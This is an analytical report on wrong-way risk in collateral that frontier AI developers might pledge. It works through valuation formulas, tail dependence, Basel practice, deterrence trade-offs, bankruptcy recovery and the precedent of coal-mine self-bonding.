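# Wrong-way risk in collateral posted by frontier AI firms

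## What collateral does and what makes it wrong-way

Collateral is an asset that one party pledges or sets aside so that another party can take it if the first breaks a promise. Wrong-way risk is the risk that this asset loses value in the same circumstances that entitle the second party to take it. The idea comes from banking and the clearing of financial contracts, and it now also applies to frontier AI developers, which are companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Such a company could cause more harm than its insurance would cover, and the assets it could most easily pledge (its own shares, stakes in other AI companies, specialized chips) may all fall in price when it gets into trouble.

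### How collateral works

With a home loan, for example, the bank takes a mortgage, which is a right to seize and sell the house if the buyer stops paying. Until then, the buyer keeps living there. In other arrangements, the debtor hands over the asset at the start. A tenant gives the landlord a deposit, and a firm that trades financial contracts transfers cash or bonds to a clearing house, or to a custodian bank that holds them for both sides.

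The beneficiary is the party that the collateral protects, such as a lender, a regulator or a fund for victims. The call is the moment when the beneficiary becomes entitled to take the collateral. The contract or the law specifies what triggers the call, which might be a missed payment, a bankruptcy filing, a court judgment or a regulator's finding that the firm broke a rule. Only the collateral's value at the call matters to the beneficiary. If shares worth $10 billion at signing have fallen by 80 percent by the time of the call, they cover only $2 billion of a claim.

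Beneficiaries want assets in advance instead of waiting to sue because of limited liability, the rule that a company's owners can lose only what they put in. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when its assets are too small to pay the damages a court could award. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, counts being judgment-proof among the distortions that can lead firms to take too little care, because it caps what they stand to lose.

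Suppose a developer has $20 billion of assets and could cause an accident that does $100 billion of harm. A $1 billion safety measure would lower the chance of that accident by two percentage points. The measure is worth 2 percent of $100 billion, or $2 billion, to the public, twice its cost. The shareholders can lose at most $20 billion, so it is worth only $400 million to them, and a board that considers only their interests will reject it.

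Setting assets aside deals with part of this problem. It can stop a $20 billion company from paying that money out in dividends, or spending it on the next training run, before the claim arrives, though it cannot turn the company into a $100 billion one. It can also improve the victims' priority in bankruptcy, where lenders who hold collateral take theirs first and people with damages claims usually share what remains. If a law required the developer to post the full $100 billion before running the risk, the developer would have to raise that money from investors, who would then have their own reasons to ask about safety.

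Insurance fills the same gap with an insurer's money, but it creates moral hazard, because a firm has less reason to be careful once the insurer bears the loss. Insurers counter this with deductibles, monitoring and refusals to pay, and Trout's article is largely about when those efforts outweigh the moral hazard. Collateral that a developer provides from its own assets keeps the developer's money at stake, but it protects the beneficiary only as well as the asset holds its value.

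### Wrong-way risk and its two kinds

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 153/2013* (2013) gives a legal definition of wrong-way risk for central counterparties, the clearing houses that stand between the buyer and seller of a contract and bear the loss if either fails. They therefore depend heavily on the collateral their members post. Under Article 1(11), a clearing house faces wrong-way risk if it holds collateral that a firm has posted or issued and that is "highly correlated" with the firm's own credit risk, meaning the chance that the firm will not pay what it owes. The article sets no numerical threshold for "highly".

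This definition covers collateral that a firm provides as well as securities it has issued, so another company's shares still count if they tend to lose value when the AI developer that pledged them is in financial trouble. The definition considers only credit risk. That suits a clearing house, which loses money when a member defaults, but a regulator holding collateral behind a safety promise might call it while the developer is financially healthy. The rest of this report therefore uses a wider sense, in which collateral is wrong-way if it loses value in whatever circumstances lead to the call, whether or not the developer defaults.

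The same article of the regulation also defines "jump to default risk", the risk that a firm fails before market prices reflect the danger. A beneficiary who watches prices can ask for more collateral as a borrower slowly weakens, but a sudden failure gives no such warning. A serious accident with an AI system could cause a failure of this kind.

Practitioners split wrong-way risk into two kinds, and the glossary entry *Wrong-way risk (WWR)*, from the trade publication Risk.net, gives the standard account. The first, specific wrong-way risk, comes from the particular firm or transaction, as when a firm posts its own bonds, or those of a closely linked company, as collateral. Similarly, a baker might secure a loan with vouchers for her own bread. The vouchers become worthless if the bakery closes, which is when the lender would need them.

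General wrong-way risk comes from a common cause outside the firm. The glossary's example is a rise in interest rates that both increases what a counterparty owes a bank and makes that counterparty more likely to default. The same risk arises when a miner in a town with one mine borrows against his house. If the price of the ore collapses and the mine closes, he and his neighbors lose their wages, and the bank has to sell the house in a town that people are leaving. The house's value does not depend on the borrower's own conduct. A lender with a thousand such loans is worse off than a lender with one, because it has to call on the collateral for all of them at the same time.

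Right-way risk is the opposite. For example, a gold producer might agree to sell gold to a bank at a fixed price on a later date. If the price of gold falls, the producer moves closer to bankruptcy, but the bank's claim on the producer shrinks because the bank must now pay more than the gold is worth. Similarly, right-way collateral tends to gain value in the circumstances in which the beneficiary calls it.

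With AI developers, the line between specific and general wrong-way risk can blur. Chips seem to carry general risk, because a slump across the AI sector would lower their value and hurt developers at the same time. But a developer may buy so many chips that its own failure would depress their price, which makes the risk partly specific. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. A contract can deal with much of the specific risk by refusing securities issued by the developer or its affiliates, as the Basel standards for banks do with a borrower's own securities. That rule doesn't remove general risk, which calls for collateral from outside the AI sector.

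### Why developers may need collateral: the limits of insurance

This matters largely because developers cannot buy enough insurance from companies with no stake in AI. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, working with the broker Aon, had secured cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. According to Dey's account for Reuters, another person put the figure significantly lower, but everyone the newspaper spoke to agreed that the cover fell far short of the multibillion-dollar claims OpenAI might face. Aon's head of cyber risk, Kevin Kalinich, told the newspaper that insurers broadly lacked "enough capacity" for the companies that build models. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, so the $300 million is best read as an upper bound from unnamed sources. Semafor compared it with the $60 billion OpenAI had raised from investors by then; it is 0.5% of that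 sum.

According to the same report, OpenAI had considered self-insurance, setting aside some of its investors' money to pay claims itself, and had discussed creating a captive, an insurance company owned by the firm it insures. Anthropic was already drawing partly on its own funds to cover potential settlements. The month before, a federal judge had given preliminary approval to its $1.5 billion copyright settlement with a group of authors.

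The shortage remained a year later. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its Form S-1, the public registration document for its stock-market listing. In it, the company told investors that a single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) quoted the company's admission that its existing policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". The filing also showed that insurance had not fully paid for the $1.5 billion settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*) and that Anthropic had given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties'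 losses without limit.

Lawyers draft the risk section of such a filing to protect the company from later shareholder suits, so they tend to list everything. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, found "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" there alongside the usual warnings. The sentence about insurers' capacity is therefore not an estimate of how much cover exists. The settlement is stronger evidence, because it was an actual liability and the insurance was not enough to cover it, even though the copyright claim was tiny next to the disasters the filing describes. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, also described insurers as withdrawing from AI risks and proposed four government measures to build up a market.

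OpenAI does not appear to have announced a captive. Anthropic is at least open to the idea. Its undated job advertisement for a *Head of Insurance & Business Risk* includes deciding when to insure, self-insure or use captives among the duties, and lists experience of forming or managing a captive as an advantage. *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth* (Naik, 2026) reports that captives are spreading quickly elsewhere in the industry, but for physical risks to data centers. Fire damage to a data center is far easier to price than harm that a model causes to third parties.

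For a victim, a great deal would depend on what the captive owned. Money that a developer merely earmarks for claims stays under its control, and its other creditors can reach it in a bankruptcy. A captive is a separate company and ought to be safer. If it held cash or government bonds, it would work much like collateral. If it lent the money back to its parent, or invested in AI shares, it would have assets on paper and little to pay with after a disaster. Trout proposes a law requiring frontier developers to insure against catastrophes and would bar "pure captives", those that insure only their owner, from meeting the requirement. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in such a law, although the company did not fund the research.)

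### Three promises that collateral might back

A developer could post collateral to secure a safety commitment, compensation for harm, or ordinary debt. As of late 2026, there are proposals related to the first two, but large deals only for debt. No frontier AI developer appears to have posted assets that a regulator could take for a broken safety commitment or a victims' fund could take after an accident.

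A developer might back a safety commitment with collateral by promising to stop training a model that fails a certain test and giving a regulator a sum that it forfeits if it carries on. The closest proposal in the current debate comes from *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026), which describes a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders. Developers would put their own money into the mutual, which would enforce standards on its members, organize peer review of incidents and pool safety research. The paper's case for it is that courts are slow and most lawsuits end in a settlement that lawyers draft, with no expert inquiry into what went wrong. The plan would put money behind safety rules, but through shared insurance rather than a deposit that one company loses for breaking one promise.

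People drafting laws have given more attention to compensation, concentrating on who should owe the money. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarizes a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable (without proof of carelessness) when their models cause catastrophic harm. The threshold is 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over twelve months. The summary includes private lawsuits, civil penalties and a ban on contracts that shift the developer's liability to others. It mentions no duty to carry insurance or post collateral, even though the institute describes the possible harm as more than any "victim, deployer, or insurer can absorb".

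Victims who won a judgment under such a law could collect from the developer only what it had left. The bill also makes all the frontier developers in a model's chain of development jointly and severally liable, so victims could seek the whole sum from any one of them. This helps if only one developer fails, but like a pledge of collateral, it can carry general wrong-way risk, because it helps much less if the accident has reduced the value of every company in the chain.

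Far more money is at stake in debt than in insurance. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a capefearadvisors newsletter based on company filings, reports that a special-purpose company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic carries about $35 billion of debt, of which the chipmaker Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. That guarantee is nearly a hundred times the highest figure reported for OpenAI's AI insurance. Lenders at this scale have had to decide and set out in contracts what chips are worth as security, whose guarantee to accept and what should happen if prices fall.

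Most of the evidence on AI collateral therefore comes from lending, and it only partly applies to collateral that backs safety commitments or compensates accident victims. A lender chooses its borrower, negotiates the terms and charges interest for the risk it keeps, while accident victims do none of these things. Older industries offer some closer comparisons, such as the US coal companies that backed their duty to restore mined land with little more than their own promise to pay. The events that trigger a call on the collateral also differ. A lender calls when the borrower stops paying, and by then the borrower's shares have usually lost most of their value. A regulator enforcing a safety commitment may call just after the developer has released a model it had promised to hold back. If investors welcome the release, the developer's shares could be worth more than when it pledged them. A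 victims' fund would call after a disaster that may have ruined the developer and frightened investors away from the whole sector, so shares that could have paid the regulator in full might leave the fund with almost nothing.

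## Calculating what collateral is worth when it is called

Before it accepts any collateral, a beneficiary can estimate the gap between what a regulator would recover and what a victims' fund would recover. It needs the value at call, E[V | call], which is the average value V of the collateral in the cases where the beneficiary calls it. Today's price, V₀, reflects all possible futures, and in most of them nobody calls the collateral.

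### Four situations that can lead to a call

In a single-firm failure, one developer becomes insolvent while the rest of the AI sector stays healthy. It might lose a lawsuit, or borrow heavily for a training run that produces a poor model. Its own shares would then be worth little or nothing. *Wrong way risk II*, a white paper on Risk.net, recommends that a lender give such shares no value from the start and treat the loan as unsecured. Chips and shares in other AI companies could hold their price, and a rival might gain the failed firm's customers.

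In a sector crash, the values of AI companies and equipment fall together without any AI-caused disaster, perhaps because investors decide that revenue will never cover the cost of the data centers. Several developers could miss payments within a few months of each other, and their lenders would all be selling similar assets to the same few buyers.

An AI disaster is an event in which an AI system causes large harm and lowers the value of AI companies. Claims are largest in this case, and share prices may drop within hours. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, explains that different AI firms might suffer losses at the same time because a court ruling can change everyone's liability and many models can have the same technical weakness. Three cloud companies also provide roughly 60 percent of the cloud services that AI agents run on. The paper covers insurers'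 losses, but the same events would hurt anyone holding AI shares as collateral.

The last situation is a breach in a boom. A solvent developer breaks a safety commitment when AI valuations are high and the breach is most profitable, and the regulator calls the collateral as a penalty.

Real events may involve more than one of these situations. For example, a large developer's insolvency could start a sector crash if its suppliers had lent it money. Still, the same asset can be worth very different amounts across the four, so a beneficiary needs to calculate what the collateral would be worth when called in each situation it cares about.

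### A formula for the value at call

Let X stand for the developer's fortunes over the next year, measured on a standard normal scale (a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). The developer fails if X falls below a threshold c. The probability of failure, p, is therefore Φ(c), the chance that a standard normal variable falls below c. If p is 2 percent, c is about −2.05.

The collateral follows a lognormal distribution, which means that its percentage changes compound and its price never falls below zero:

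V = V₀ · exp(σZ − σ²/2)

Z is another standard normal variable, and σ is the collateral's volatility, roughly the size of a typical yearly move. The term −σ²/2 gives the price zero drift, so the average of V over all outcomes equals V₀. The correlation between X and Z is ρ. A positive ρ means the collateral tends to lose value when the developer does badly.

The average value in the failure cases is the average of V counted only where X < c, divided by the chance of failure:

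E[V | failure] = E[V · 1{X < c}] / p

The symbol 1{X < c} equals 1 when the firm fails and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by V gives more weight to outcomes in which the collateral is valuable. For normal variables, weighting by exp(σZ − σ²/2) has a simple effect: it moves the average of X from 0 to ρσ and leaves its spread unchanged. The weighted chance that X falls below c is therefore Φ(c − ρσ), and

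E[V | failure] / V₀ = Φ(c − ρσ) / p

Suppose the collateral consists of AI-sector shares with a volatility of 60 percent and a correlation of 0.7 with the developer's fortunes. Then ρσ is 0.42, c − ρσ is about −2.47, and Φ(−2.47) is about 0.67 percent. The failure cases make up 2 percent of outcomes but account for only 0.67 percent of the collateral's expected value, so the average value in those cases is a third of today's price. To recover $10 billion on average, the beneficiary needs about $30 billion of shares at signing.

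The table repeats the calculation for other assets, with p at 2 percent throughout. The inputs are illustrations and not estimates.

| Collateral | Volatility σ | Correlation ρ | Share of value kept at failure | Posted to recover $10 billion on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 0% | none | 100% | $10 billion |
| Broad share index | 20% | 0.4 | 82% | $12 billion |
| AI-sector shares | 60% | 0.7 | 33% | $30 billion |
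| AI-sector shares, failure mostly the firm's own doing | 60% | 0.2 | 74% | $13.5 billion |
| A right-way asset | 30% | −0.2 | 115% | $8.7 billion |

The index loses 18 percent on average, slightly more than the standard 15 percent haircut on index shares covers. The two rows for AI-sector shares show that their value depends on the situation. In a single-firm failure with a correlation of 0.2, they do nearly as well as the index.

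Volatility and correlation enter the formula only as the product ρσ, so an asset with low volatility and a high correlation with the developer can be as bad as a volatile one with a low correlation. The AI shares also lose more of their value when the developer's probability of failure is lower. They keep 44 percent if p is 10 percent, but only 27 percent if p is 0.5 percent, because a sturdier developer fails only in a worse year, which is also worse for the shares.

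The collateral's average value overstates what the beneficiary would collect, because a secured creditor normally has to return any surplus over the claim. If a developer posted $30 billion of AI shares against a $10 billion claim, the shares would be worth less than the claim in nearly 60 percent of failures. After returning any surplus, the beneficiary would collect about $8.2 billion on average. To cover the full claim in nine failures out of ten, the developer would have to post close to $60 billion of shares.

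Similar formulas are used to price derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. *Credit valuation adjustment wrong-way risk in a Gaussian copula model*, an article in the Journal of Credit Risk, derives an analytical expression for a bank's expected loss when a counterparty's default and the size of its debt are linked. A copula is the part of a joint distribution that describes how two quantities move together, separately from how each behaves alone. The formula above links the firm and the collateral through two correlated normal variables, so its copula is Gaussian, or normal.

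### Adding a sudden drop

The formula has no separate place for the shock of a disaster. An easy way to add one is to suppose that the collateral loses a further fraction J of its value at the moment of the disaster:

E[V | disaster] / V₀ = (1 − J) · Φ(c − ρσ) / p

If AI-sector shares drop by a further half, they are worth 17 percent of their original value instead of 33 percent, and recovering $10 billion takes collateral originally worth about $60 billion. If the broad index drops by a further 10 percent, it is worth 74 percent of its original value, and $13.5 billion of collateral is enough. These further drops raise the collateral required by $30 billion for AI shares and about $1.5 billion for the index.

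If only one failure in four follows a disaster, the average drop is a quarter of J, and the AI shares keep 29 percent of their starting price across all failures. But victims of the disaster would be collecting from shares worth 17 percent of that price, and they would probably have the largest claims.

In *Jumping with default*, Mercurio and Li use a similar device for derivatives, making market prices jump when a counterparty defaults. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, requires something like it in narrow circumstances. Under its *Internal models method for counterparty credit risk*, a bank must value a derivative on a single company's shares as though that company had already jumped to default if the company has a legal connection to the counterparty and the bank has identified specific wrong-way risk. An option on a subsidiary's shares could meet this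 test, but one on a rival developer's shares would not, since the two firms have no legal tie. Nobody has measured J for the second case, so a beneficiary has to choose a value.

### Why the normal model understates joint extremes

Two pairs of variables can have the same correlation but differ in how often both collapse together. Haugh (2016) illustrates this in *An Introduction to Copulas* with 5,000 simulated points from each of two distributions. In both, the variables follow the same normal distributions and have a correlation of about 0.7, but one uses a normal copula and the other a Gumbel copula, which ties the variables more closely at one extreme. Large joint moves are much more common with the Gumbel copula.

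The normal copula lacks tail dependence, the tendency of extreme outcomes to occur together. Under a normal copula with a correlation of 0.7, if the developer has one of its worst 2 percent of years, the AI shares have about a 31 percent chance of having one of theirs. For one-in-a-thousand years, the chance is about 16 percent, and it shrinks toward zero as the events become rarer. A Student's t copula, a common alternative, keeps it well above zero. With the same correlation and four degrees of freedom (lower numbers mean more joint extremes), the chance is about 44 percent for the worst 2 percent of years and levels off at 39 percent for the rarest events.

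Most of the evidence from share prices favors tail dependence. Mashal, Naldi and Zeevi (2003), in *Extreme events and multi-name credit derivatives*, studied daily data for the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index from the end of 2000 to November 2002. A t copula with 12 or 13 degrees of freedom fitted best, and they rejected the normal copula with almost no chance of error. They also compared daily with monthly returns from 1991 to 2001. Monthly returns on single shares looked closer to normal, as expected when many small moves add up, but the shares' tendency to crash together did not weaken. This matters because a developer may keep its collateral in place for years.

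*Extreme Correlation of International Equity Markets* (Longin and Solnik, 2001) examined monthly data on the five largest stock markets from 1958 to 1996. It rejected normality for large falls but not for large rises, and found that correlations increased in bear markets but not in bull markets. A correlation estimated from good years would therefore be too low for a crash.

Malevergne and Sornette, in *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences*, found that most pairs of major stocks were compatible with a normal copula. But their data also could not rule out a t copula with enough degrees of freedom, and they warned that for highly correlated assets the normal copula might miss up to three in five of the extreme events that happen together. The choice between the two copulas is hard to settle because joint crashes are rare in any sample.

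The choice of copula affects the spread of the beneficiary's outcomes more than the average. Replacing the normal copula in the worked example with a t copula with four degrees of freedom leaves the average value at call near a third, because the t copula also makes good outcomes more likely. But the chance that the shares keep less than 24 percent of their value rises from 31 to 44 percent. If the extra dependence appears only in crashes, as Longin and Solnik's results suggest, no additional good outcomes offset the bad ones, and the average falls too. Raising the correlation to 0.9 roughly approximates this effect. The shares then keep an average of 24 percent of their value, and the developer has to post $42 billion.

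### How banks handle the same problem

Banks face this question whenever they trade derivatives, since a counterparty may default just when it owes them most. Hull and White (2012), in *CVA and Wrong-Way Risk*, proposed a simple answer. (CVA, or credit valuation adjustment, is the amount a bank takes off the value of its contracts to allow for a counterparty's default.) They tie the counterparty's hazard rate, its chance of defaulting in the next short interval, to variables that the bank already simulates. One version of the relation is

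h = exp(a + b·w)

where h is the hazard rate and w is, for example, the value of what the counterparty owes. A positive b gives wrong-way risk and a negative b gives right-way risk. The bank sets a so that the overall probability of default still matches the one it infers from market prices. It then simulates thousands of paths for interest rates, currencies and so on, and on each path the danger of default rises and falls with w. Hull and White tested the method on portfolios of 25 contracts that depended on five market variables.

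A holder of AI shares could let w be the percentage fall in AI share prices. Suppose the developer has a 2 percent annual chance of failure today, and the holder judges that this would rise to 8 percent if AI shares halved. These figures fix b and imply that a 25 percent fall would double the chance of failure to 4 percent. People who know the industry can debate such figures more easily than a correlation between two unobserved normal variables. However, *Stochastic Intensity Models of Wrong Way Risk*, a Federal Reserve paper, argues that in models built on hazard rates, the loss with wrong-way risk need not exceed the loss under independence. A positive b alone therefore does not make the estimate cautious.

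The Basel Committee's method is cruder. A bank calculates roughly what the counterparty would owe it on average over the coming year and multiplies the result by a factor called alpha, set at 1.4, so an average exposure of $100 million counts as $140 million. Alpha represents the capital figure from a full simulation in which exposures and defaults can move together, divided by the figure from a calculation that treats each exposure as a fixed loan. A bank may seek approval to estimate its own alpha, but the estimate cannot be below 1.2. Supervisors can require more than 1.4 from a bank with particularly high general wrong-way risk or with few, large counterparties.

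In the worked example, the multiplier comparable to Basel's is the amount posted divided by the amount recovered, about 1.2 for the broad index and 3.0 for AI-sector shares. Basel's multiplier of 1.4 corresponds to collateral that keeps 71 percent of its value, which requires ρσ of about 0.14, a third of the figure assumed for the AI shares. The comparison is loose because Basel's multiplier applies across all of a bank's counterparties and the example has only one. But a regulator that used 1.4 as a safety margin for AI shares would hold less than half the collateral it needed.

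Basel also requires banks to run their models with data from a period of market stress and to use the results if they are higher. Pykhtin (2012), in *General wrong-way risk and stress calibration of exposure*, argued that this is the wrong way to correct for wrong-way risk, because stressed inputs raise exposures in every scenario, whereas wrong-way risk raises them in the scenarios where the counterparty defaults. He proposed a formula with one parameter for the strength of the link between exposure and default. The same objection would apply to a beneficiary that raised σ without changing ρ.

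All these methods take the strength of the link as an input, and the data for estimating it are thin even for ordinary companies. Mashal and colleagues note that defaults are so rare that researchers use share prices as a substitute. Frontier AI developers have no default history. Suppose five developers had each operated for five years without failing. If failures were independent, a failure rate of up to about 11 percent a year would still be consistent with that record at the 95 percent confidence level. The record would also contain no information about what collateral is worth after a failure. Basel requires banks to test their exposure models against historical data before using them, which nobody could do here.

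A beneficiary can still calculate a worst-case loss. *Bounding Wrong-Way Risk in Measuring Counterparty Risk* (Glasserman and Yang, 2015) keeps the bank's separate models of market prices and of default, and finds the pairing of the two that produces the largest loss. With many simulated price paths and possible default dates, this search is a linear program, a type of optimization that computers solve quickly. Because the worst pairing is unlikely to occur, the paper also adds a penalty for pairings that are far from independent. Varying the penalty gives loss estimates ranging from no link between prices and default to the strongest possible link.

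With one asset and one period, the worst case is that the developer fails in exactly the 2 percent of cases where the collateral does worst, which corresponds to ρ = 1 in the formula. AI-sector shares then keep 20 percent of their value, so the $10 billion claim would need $50 billion of them as backing. The broad index keeps 61 percent, so the claim would need $16.5 billion of it. Even in this worst case, the index holds its value much better than AI shares do with a correlation of 0.7, so a beneficiary that cannot estimate ρ can still learn a good deal from σ. The bound depends on the lognormal curve being right, and a sudden drop J can push the value below it.

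### When volatile collateral deters better than cash

Everything so far concerns compensation, where the beneficiary needs the money and a falling price hurts it. Deterrence works differently. A penalty deters if the developer expects to lose more from breaking its promise than it gains:

probability of detection × forfeited value > gain from the breach

"Detection" here has to include the regulator's willingness to take the collateral after finding a breach. The left side depends on how much the forfeited asset is worth to the developer, so the regulator could in principle destroy it.

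The gain from being first to release a stronger model may well rise with AI valuations, because investors are paying more for each dollar of AI revenue. A fixed sum that deters a firm today may therefore be too small in a boom, while a pledge of AI shares rises in value along with the gain.

Suppose the developer pledges either $2 billion in cash or AI shares worth $2 billion at signing, and a breach has a 50 percent chance of being detected. In an ordinary market, the developer would gain $0.8 billion from a breach. In a boom, AI share values and the gain both triple. The last row of the table describes a slump in which the shares have lost 80 percent of their value and the developer is close to failing. A breach might then save it, and that chance is worth $0.6 billion to it.

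| Market | Gain from breach | Expected loss with cash | Expected loss with AI shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $0.8 billion | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Boom | $2.4 billion | $1.0 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Slump, developer close to failing | $0.6 billion | $1.0 billion | $0.2 billion |

Cash does not deter a breach in the boom, and neither do AI shares in the slump. Even in the boom, the shares deter a breach only if detection is likely enough. At a 25 percent chance of detection, the expected loss is $1.5 billion, less than the firm would gain from the breach. A cash deposit would work in all three markets only if it exceeded $4.8 billion, far more than an ordinary market requires.

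Coffee (1981), in *No Soul to Damn*, proposed a version of this idea, an "equity fine" that a company pays by issuing new shares to a fund for victims. A company's market value includes the future profits investors expect, so such a fine can be larger than any sum the company could pay in cash. Coffee (2021) complained that cash fines now seem mainly to raise the share price. He also expected large shareholders to police management if they stood to lose. Coffee's fine comes after the offense, while a pledge gives the beneficiary a claim on the shares beforehand, but both make the penalty grow with the company's success.

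Under the value-at-call formula, the AI shares are worth 33 percent of their starting price in a failure, but 168 percent if breaches happen when the developer's fortunes X are in the top fifth of outcomes. The broad index is worth 112 percent in the second case. If a contract allowed both kinds of call, and each were equally likely, the shares' average value at call would be almost exactly 100 percent. That average would make them look as safe as cash, even though a victims' fund calling them after a failure would get only a third of their starting price.

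The share price may fall once the breach becomes public, before the regulator can take the shares. In the boom example, the pledged shares are worth $6 billion, and a fall of more than 20 percent would bring half their value below the $2.4 billion gain. A fall reduces what the regulator collects, but its effect on deterrence depends on its cause. If news of the breach cuts the shares' value to $3.6 billion and the regulator then takes them, the developer still loses the full $6 billion by breaking its promise, part through the fall in price and the rest through forfeiture. A developer that had bought protection against a fall would recover the first part and lose only $3.6 billion.

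Delay can shrink the penalty. If the case takes two years and the boom ends in the meantime for unrelated reasons, the developer keeps a gain made at boom prices and gives up shares at slump prices. It would have borne the fall in the shares even if it had kept them, so only their reduced value counts as a penalty.

The slump raises a harder problem. Limited liability leaves the owners of a nearly insolvent company with little to lose from a risky move, and the threat of losing shares that have already lost most of their value does almost nothing more to deter them. Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* gives a medieval example. John Marshal gave King Stephen his son William as a hostage, broke the agreement, and told the king that he still had the hammer and anvil to forge more sons. Stephen had overestimated what the hostage was worth to the man who gave it, and he was too soft-hearted to kill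 the boy. A regulator holding depressed AI shares could likewise overestimate what they are worth to the owners who posted them, and it might hesitate to take the shares if doing so would put a struggling developer out of business.

Cash is better in a slump, though the table slightly overstates its benefit. If the developer's debts already exceed its assets, a returned deposit would go to its creditors, so the shareholders would lose little by forfeiting it. Cash still deters a developer that is struggling but solvent.

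A mix of cash and AI shares can cover all three markets in the example with a smaller pledge than cash alone. Pledging $1 billion in cash and $1.3 billion in AI shares produces an expected loss of $1.15 billion in the ordinary market, $2.45 billion in the boom and $0.63 billion in the slump. The expected loss exceeds the gain in each market, though not always by much. This pledge is worth $2.3 billion at signing, while a pledge of cash alone would have to exceed $4.8 billion. After an AI disaster, however, only the $1 billion in cash would be certain to hold its value for victims.

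## The developer's own shares, bonds and promises to pay

With most collateral, the beneficiary has to estimate how closely its value follows the developer's fortunes. There is little to estimate with the developer's own securities, because their value comes from the same assets and profits that the developer would use to pay the claim. If those run short, the securities lose value too. Margin rules for banks generally exclude such securities for this reason.

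### What a beneficiary would recover in bankruptcy

Bankruptcy law sets the order in which people collect from a failed company. Lenders that hold collateral come first, up to the value of that collateral. The costs of the bankruptcy and a few protected debts, such as some unpaid wages and taxes, come next. Ordinary unsecured creditors, who include most bondholders, suppliers and people with damages claims, then share what remains in proportion to what the company owes them. Shareholders receive nothing until the creditors have recovered in full.

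Many large American companies reorganize under Chapter 11 of the bankruptcy code instead of closing. They keep operating while they negotiate with their creditors, who often accept new shares in place of what they are owed. The original shares usually end up worthless.

Suppose a developer fails with $24 billion of assets. Chips make up half of that and secure $12 billion of loans, which leaves $12 billion for everyone else. The developer owes $10 billion to a victims' fund and $50 billion to other unsecured creditors. Before bankruptcy costs, each unsecured creditor gets 20 cents on the dollar, so the fund, which relied on the developer's unsecured promise to pay, collects $2 billion.

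If the developer had also pledged new shares, however many, the fund would still collect $2 billion, because the shares rank behind $60 billion of unsecured debt.

Pledged bonds may protect the fund slightly better. Suppose the developer had pledged $10 billion of its own newly issued unsecured bonds to the fund. A bankruptcy court might refuse to count one debt twice, in which case the bonds would add nothing. If the court counted both the original debt and the bonds, the fund would hold $20 billion of the $70 billion in claims and collect about $3.4 billion, at the expense of the other creditors. It would need $240 billion of the developer's bonds to recover the full $10 billion.

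| What the developer provided | Fund collects | Other unsecured creditors collect |
|---|---|---|
| A bare promise | $2.0 billion | 20 cents on the dollar |
| New shares | $2.0 billion | 20 cents |
| $10 billion of its own bonds, if the court counts them | $3.4 billion | 17 cents |
| $10 billion in cash, held by a custodian | $10.0 billion | 4 cents |

Cash protects its holder because it left the developer's control before the failure. The last column shows who bears the cost of that protection, and so why other lenders may object when a developer offers it.

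While the developer is solvent, all of these pledges have value. A bare promise then works like an ordinary fine that the company can afford, and shares may deter a breach in a boom better than cash. But even then, new shares are worth a little less than the market price before they were issued, because issuing them adds nothing to what the company owns. If a company with 900 million shares trading at $100 pledges 100 million new ones, a beneficiary that takes them owns a tenth of a $90 billion company. Its stake is worth $9 billion rather than $10 billion, and the existing shareholders bear the cost.

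### How coal companies guaranteed their own cleanup

American coal companies made bare promises of this kind on a large scale. The Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977 requires coal companies to restore the land after mining it, for instance by regrading and replanting it. A company might go bankrupt first, so the act also requires a financial guarantee, which the regulator can use to do the work itself.

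The guarantee usually takes one of three forms, according to *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. With a surety bond, the miner pays another company to guarantee the cleanup. With a collateral bond, the miner provides an asset such as cash, government bonds or a claim on real estate. With a self-bond, the miner simply promises to pay. The act lets each state decide whether to accept self-bonds.

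Only companies with a history of solvency and continuous operation could self-bond. They also needed a credit rating of A or better, a net worth of at least $10 million, or at least $20 million of fixed assets in the United States. A company's self-bonds could not exceed 25 percent of its tangible net worth in the country. Companies that qualified on their accounts instead of their credit rating also had to meet two ratios, as Cohn (2018), in *Now Is the Time to End Self-Bonding*, explains. Total liabilities could be at most 2.5 times net worth, and current assets had to be at least 1.2 times current liabilities. (Cohn wrote for the Western Organization of Resource Councils, a group that campaigned against self-bonding.)

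The federal Office of Surface Mining Reclamation and Enforcement (OSMRE) approved these rules in 1983. It wanted tests that state regulators could apply without hiring financial experts, and it reasoned that some companies were so sound that they were unlikely to go bankrupt.

The tests relied on backward-looking accounts, which could be badly wrong about a shrinking industry. After its bankruptcy, Peabody Energy cut the stated value of its land and coal by 63 percent, from $10.3 billion to $3.8 billion. Its applications to self-bond had used the old figures. The 25 percent cap was also hard to enforce, because a state might not know what a company had promised elsewhere.

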